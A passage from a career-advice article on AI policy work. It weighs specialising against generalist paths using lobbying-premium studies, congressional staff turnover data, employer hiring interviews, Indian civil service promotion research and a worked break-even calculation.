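| What the lobbying team included | Extra amount clients paid |
|---|---|
| A specialist in one of the issues | About 3–5% |
| Someone connected to a politician working on one of the issues | About 8–10% |

The average report was worth $63,200, so a connection added roughly $5,000 to $6,300. Bertrand and colleagues then estimated how much individual lobbyists added to the price, using outside lobbyists who had been active for at least six years. Having many political connections added about 6–10%. Specialists earned no premium, and lobbyists who concentrated on fewer issues tended to bring in less.

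Contacts also influenced what lobbyists worked on. When a politician moved to a new committee, lobbyists connected to that politician often took up the new committee's issues. Specialists did this less than other lobbyists.

When spending on an issue rose, its specialists didn't earn more on average, which is discouraging for those waiting for a policy window. Other lobbyists started working on the issue, and most of them weren't specialists in it. But an expert could have more influence on a bill without charging clients more.

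Politicians did seem to value expertise in another way. About 17% of the non-specialists connected to a typical politician belonged to the opposite party. The share was about 9 percentage points higher among specialists, which suggests that politicians are more willing to listen to opponents who know the subject. Contacts, by contrast, lost value when their party lost power. Republican lobbyists brought in up to 30% more than Democratic ones while Republicans controlled the White House and Congress.

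The measures of specialization and relationships are rough. Someone who spent three-quarters of their time on other issues could still count as a specialist, and the index measures how narrowly people worked, not how much they knew. Donation records also leave out many relationships. Of 127 lobbyists with a relative in Congress, only 39% had donated to that relative.

Lobbying is most like engagement work in AI policy, which involves persuading busy legislators who have to decide whom to trust. It is much less like writing chip rules at an agency or doing research at a think tank, since clients don't pay officials or researchers for access to politicians. The data also end in 2008, long before AI policy became a sizeable field. Specialists can have good contacts too, like the CSET researchers who moved into the White House. The study is therefore a better reason for newcomers to build relationships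 than to avoid specialising.

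## How employer, seniority and time available change the choice

A congressional office may need advice on AI, trade and broadband in the same afternoon, while a research institute may pay someone to work on one question for two years. The same knowledge can therefore be far more valuable to one employer than to another.

### Congress

In a small House office, a legislative assistant may follow five or six policy areas and also deal with constituents. Senate offices are usually larger, so each assistant covers fewer areas. Committee staff tend to cover fewer subjects than staff in members' personal offices, and they review every bill on those subjects that comes before the committee. Committees also hire specialists such as economists and investigators, whereas many personal offices prefer to promote people they have already worked with.

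Even people who enter Congress as technical experts end up with mixed portfolios. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* lists the new jobs of five technologists who came to Congress on its 2025 fellowship and stayed on as staff:

| Office | Job title | Portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Cynthia Lummis | Policy adviser | AI, technology, innovation, export controls, data centre permits |
| Representative Jan Schakowsky | Legislative assistant | Labour and trade, commerce and manufacturing, consumer protection, telecommunications, emerging technologies |
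| Representative John McGuire | Legislative assistant | Defence technology, cybersecurity, telecommunications, trade |
| Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee | Technical policy adviser | Emerging technologies such as AI and quantum, technology procurement, cybersecurity |
| House Foreign Affairs Committee | Professional staff member | Export controls on emerging technology, global technology standards, internet freedom and foreign censorship |

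Only two of the five portfolios list AI. An export control specialist could clearly use their knowledge in Lummis's office and on the Foreign Affairs Committee, but in Schakowsky's office they would probably spend most weeks on something else. Staff without a technical background may well have even broader portfolios.

House staff also change jobs quickly. Kao and Ji (2025), in *Puppetmasters or Pawns?*, used payroll records from 2016 to 2022 to follow roughly 15,000 people who worked in representatives' personal offices. On average they stayed in Congress for just over two years and held each job title for 1.3 years. These figures probably understate how long people stay, because the records miss any time worked before 2016 or after 2022. The figures also include press and constituent staff, and only about a quarter of staff worked on legislation at any one time. Still, someone who changes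 jobs after 16 months has little time to master a subject. Congressional staff are more likely to build expertise in overseeing the executive branch when their jobs are more secure.

These staff matter despite their short stays. Kao and Ji estimate that staff account for at least 40% of the difference in how many bills more and less productive offices write. Personal staff probably have most influence when drafting a bill, since committee staff lead on hearings and amendments.

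Specialist congressional staff face a particular risk when their boss loses an election. Byun and Raffiee (2023), in *Career Specialization, Involuntary Worker-Firm Separations, and Employment Outcomes*, studied staff whose bosses narrowly won or lost re-election. Chance plays a large part in very close races, so the staff who lose their jobs should otherwise be similar to those who keep them. Among staff who lost their jobs this way, generalists did better afterwards than specialists. Specialists seemed to do better than generalists when they left by choice, though that evidence is only correlational. A specialist who works for a member in a marginal seat therefore has good reason to look for the next job before polling day.

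### Agencies and the White House

Federal agencies are usually better places to use deep knowledge. *The US AI policy landscape* says they often reward technical expertise and skill at getting things done in a bureaucracy. Most agency staff are career civil servants who stay when the president changes, so they have longer to learn a subject and use it. These jobs are not completely safe, though, and the Bureau of Industry and Security lost staff in 2025.

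White House staff cover broad portfolios and constantly react to crises and headlines. A specialist may get the job because of expertise in one subject and then have to handle many others. Most staff arrive after years in Congress, agencies or think tanks. 80,000 Hours says strong networks and proven expertise can sometimes make up for missing credentials.

### Research organisations and AI companies

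Research organisations have asked most clearly for deep knowledge of a topic. In 2023, a small, unnamed group of people hiring for AI governance at research organisations, think tanks and AI companies said in interviews what they needed. For research jobs, they thought it was often very valuable to know a lot about one or two important topics that few others understood, such as AI hardware, information security or China's AI industry.

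They all wanted people who could develop policy, but few candidates could. The work requires judging whether a policy would do more good than harm and knowing exactly what an official would have to do to carry it out. For example, a researcher might be able to argue that governments should track AI chips without knowing which agency could require it. Think tanks also wanted people who could write a decision memo quickly when a policy window opened.

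Governance teams at some AI companies wanted both policy researchers, to work out what the company itself should do, and people who could explain policies to colleagues and build agreement internally. Building agreement depends much more on social skills and on knowing how the company makes decisions, so a specialist in compute governance would fit the research job better.

These interviews are more than three years old and covered too few employers to show what employers across the field wanted. Newer evidence puts more weight on policy experience. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) draws on answers from 38 leaders of organisations working on AI safety. They had trouble finding people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI. 80,000 Hours concluded that one to three years of general policy experience is plenty for someone entering AI policy, and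 that people don't need a niche skill set to contribute.

Teichman's *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* reports on 23 interviews held in late 2025 by MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers. In governance, the main shortage was of people with both substantial policy knowledge and direct government experience. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch. But few of the 23 interviews were about governance, and both studies focused on AI safety organisations, whose needs may differ from those of a congressional committee or an ordinary think tank.

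GovAI sets no specific requirements for its three-month research fellowship, and fellows spend the first two weeks exploring the field before choosing a project. For a more senior post, GovAI's *Research Fellow* lists as essential both established expertise in a relevant area and broad familiarity with AI governance. Applicants who get far enough in the hiring process also write a detailed research agenda for their first two years.

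Although these are hiring criteria rather than career advice, they suggest that a beginner can join GovAI without a settled specialism but will need one to get the senior research job. GovAI accepts US policy as an area of deep expertise, as it does subjects such as cybersecurity. It could therefore consider someone who spent six years on different issues in Congress a specialist, even if their colleagues there saw them as a generalist.

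### How seniority widens a job

Promotion usually adds work outside a person's own subject. A GovAI Research Fellow does research, but also supervises junior researchers and helps assess new hires. In a House office, the chief of staff oversees communications and constituent work as well as legislation. Kao and Ji found that after people become chief of staff, they contribute less to the number of bills their office writes. They may still have more influence, because a count of bills doesn't show who persuaded the member to support one.

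Teichman found that many organisations have too few senior people who can supervise and train juniors, so they hire people who need little supervision. Most of this evidence comes from technical research, but a policy specialist who never learns to manage could also be unable to train juniors.

Ferguson and Hasan (2013), in *Specialization and Career Dynamics*, followed the careers of officers in the Indian Administrative Service, the country's elite civil service, from 1974 to 2008 and found that promotion favoured specialists. Officers moved between fields such as defence, finance and transport, and according to Eule (2013), a Stanford account of the study, they didn't choose how specialised their careers became. The researchers say in Social Science Space's *To Succeed, Should You Specialize?* (2013) that this rules out self-selection, in which people likely to succeed anyway choose to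 specialise.

Vaishnav and Khosla (2016), in *The Indian Administrative Service Meets Big Data*, describe the measure and the results. Ferguson and Hasan counted the months each officer had spent in each field, and took account of age, education, gender, length of service and changes of party control in each state. They compared officers with an average level of specialisation to those one standard deviation above it, which is roughly the level that separates the most specialised sixth from everyone else if the scores follow a bell curve. The more specialised officers were:

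- 36% more likely to get a sought-after posting with the central government early in their careers
- 43% more likely to become a joint secretary, a senior post overseeing a particular government department, later on

Specialising helped for different reasons at different career stages. Early on, specialised officers got better jobs, but usually outside their specialty, except in finance. Ferguson and Hasan infer that specialising had served as a sign of general ability. Later, the jobs did match the officers' experience, so their knowledge itself seems to have helped. Similarly, in AI policy, a good paper on chip controls might get someone a first job on a different topic, and their knowledge of chip controls might become useful only ten years later.

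This comparison calls for caution. Indian politicians often use transfers to punish officers, and Vaishnav and Khosla mention one who was moved 47 times in 24 years after exposing corruption. An officer who annoys ministers could therefore have a varied career and fewer promotions without the variety causing the missed promotions. Controlling for changes of party would account for only some of this. The service is also made up of generalists, so even its more specialised officers may know much less about their subject than an American chip expert knows about chips.

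Indian officers also stay with one employer for most of their careers, while congressional staff can suddenly lose their jobs when their member loses an election. That may be why specialising looks safer in the Indian study than it does for congressional staff.

### How much time is left

80,000 Hours advises putting career capital before specialisation, except for people who expect the most important AI policy decisions to come within three to five years. *The US AI policy landscape* suggests that they focus on AI sooner, while still building career capital. They might take a short or part-time master's degree instead of a law degree or PhD, apply for a fellowship such as Horizon's or TechCongress', or work in Congress, where many jobs require only a bachelor's degree and promotion can be quick.

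They can follow this advice without specialising in one subject, as a congressional assistant who covers AI along with four other issues would. But it does make some specialisms impractical. Someone who starts a three-year law degree to work on AI liability, or starts learning Chinese from scratch, could miss most of the period they care about.

Some people who work on AI policy are more optimistic about how fast a newcomer can specialise. They have seen many people go from knowing very little to being a top expert in a niche, and contributing significantly to policy, within 12 months. This is plausible for some parts of AI policy, which are so new that nobody has more than a couple of years' head start, or so narrow that a newcomer can read nearly everything about them in a few months.

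But this evidence comes from people who succeeded, so it shows that a fast rise is possible but not how likely it is. Ten people could have succeeded out of 20 who tried, or out of 1,000. Those ten may also have started with advantages that took much longer than a year to gain, such as an engineering degree or a friend in the right office. A better test would follow everyone who took up a niche in the same year and see what they were doing 12 months later.

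The same optimists also advise people to prepare broadly and stay flexible, because expertise may go out of date before it has much effect. They point out that some of the people who mattered most in March 2020 had no special preparation for a pandemic, but were in the right place and reacted quickly. 80,000 Hours draws nearly the opposite lesson from COVID-19, that long-time biosecurity specialists became trusted advisers. Both could be true, and nobody seems to have counted how many influential advisers came from each group.

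### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation shows how the choice depends on the chance of a policy window. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose a specialist's influence is 10 if a window opens for their subject and 2 if it doesn't, while a generalist's influence is 4 either way. If p is the chance that a window opens, the specialist's average influence is:

10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p

This is greater than 4 when p is above (4 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 25%. On these numbers, someone who thinks their subject has a 40% chance of a window should specialise, and someone who thinks the chance is 10% should not.

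The threshold falls if more of the specialist's knowledge is useful elsewhere. If their influence without a window is 3 instead of 2, specialising is the better choice when p is greater than (4 − 3)/(10 − 3), or about 14%. This favours specialising in a subject that several kinds of employer want, such as compute governance, over specialising in the details of a single rule.

Time affects the chance of a window. Suppose there is a 10% chance of one each year, and the specialist needs a year to learn the subject. With three years left, they would be ready for only the last two, which gives them a 19% chance of at least one window. That is below the original 25% threshold. With ten years left, the chance would be 61%. Short timelines therefore seem to favour generalists, unless windows also become more frequent as AI advances. If the yearly chance were 20%, the specialist with three years left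 would have a 36% chance and should specialise after all. (The influence scores stay the same in these examples, though a longer career would probably raise all of them.)

The model leaves out a good deal, including the benefit generalists can get from windows. If a window raised the generalist's influence from 4 to 6, the original threshold would rise from 25% to 33%. Officials may also call a different expert when the window opens, so p should be the chance that a window opens and this specialist gets to use it. That chance is lower in a subject with many specialists.

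A specialist with a 30% chance of a window does better than the generalist on average but still has a 70% chance of doing worse. Someone with savings and a secure job may accept that risk more easily than someone who can't afford a few bad years. The model doesn't account for whether a person would enjoy the work or be good at it, or whether the policy they influence would do any good.

### Mixed paths

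Someone can start as a generalist, perhaps as a legislative assistant, and specialise after seeing which issues come up and which ones they are good at. This suits a recent graduate with no strong technical background. If one to three years of general policy experience is enough, as 80,000 Hours suggests, they could start specialising after roughly that long. They may never specialise, though, if each promotion brings a new portfolio.

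Others specialize first and broaden later, which makes more sense for people who already have a skill that takes years to learn, such as chip engineering or fluent Mandarin. TechCongress advises engineers to choose a policy area narrow enough to act on but broad enough to stay relevant. The five technologists who joined congressional staffs in 2025 took roughly this path, since they arrived with technical expertise and now cover several issues each. They will have to work to keep that expertise up to date, because an assistant who covers telecommunications and trade has little time to read about new chip designs.

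Someone in a broad job can also build a niche within it, much as Brundage recommends. A legislative assistant who covers defence technology, cybersecurity, telecommunications and trade could choose chip export controls, which matter to both trade and defence. They could volunteer for every bill on the subject, get to know the officials who write the rules and become the person other offices call about it. They would probably have less influence than a full-time specialist if an opportunity to change the controls arose, but more if it didn't, because they would still have the rest of their portfolio.

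How well this works depends on the employer. An assistant whose member sits on the committee that handles export controls can build the niche during the working day. If the member has no interest in chips, the assistant would have to do most of that work in the evenings, and might do better to choose another niche or work for another member.
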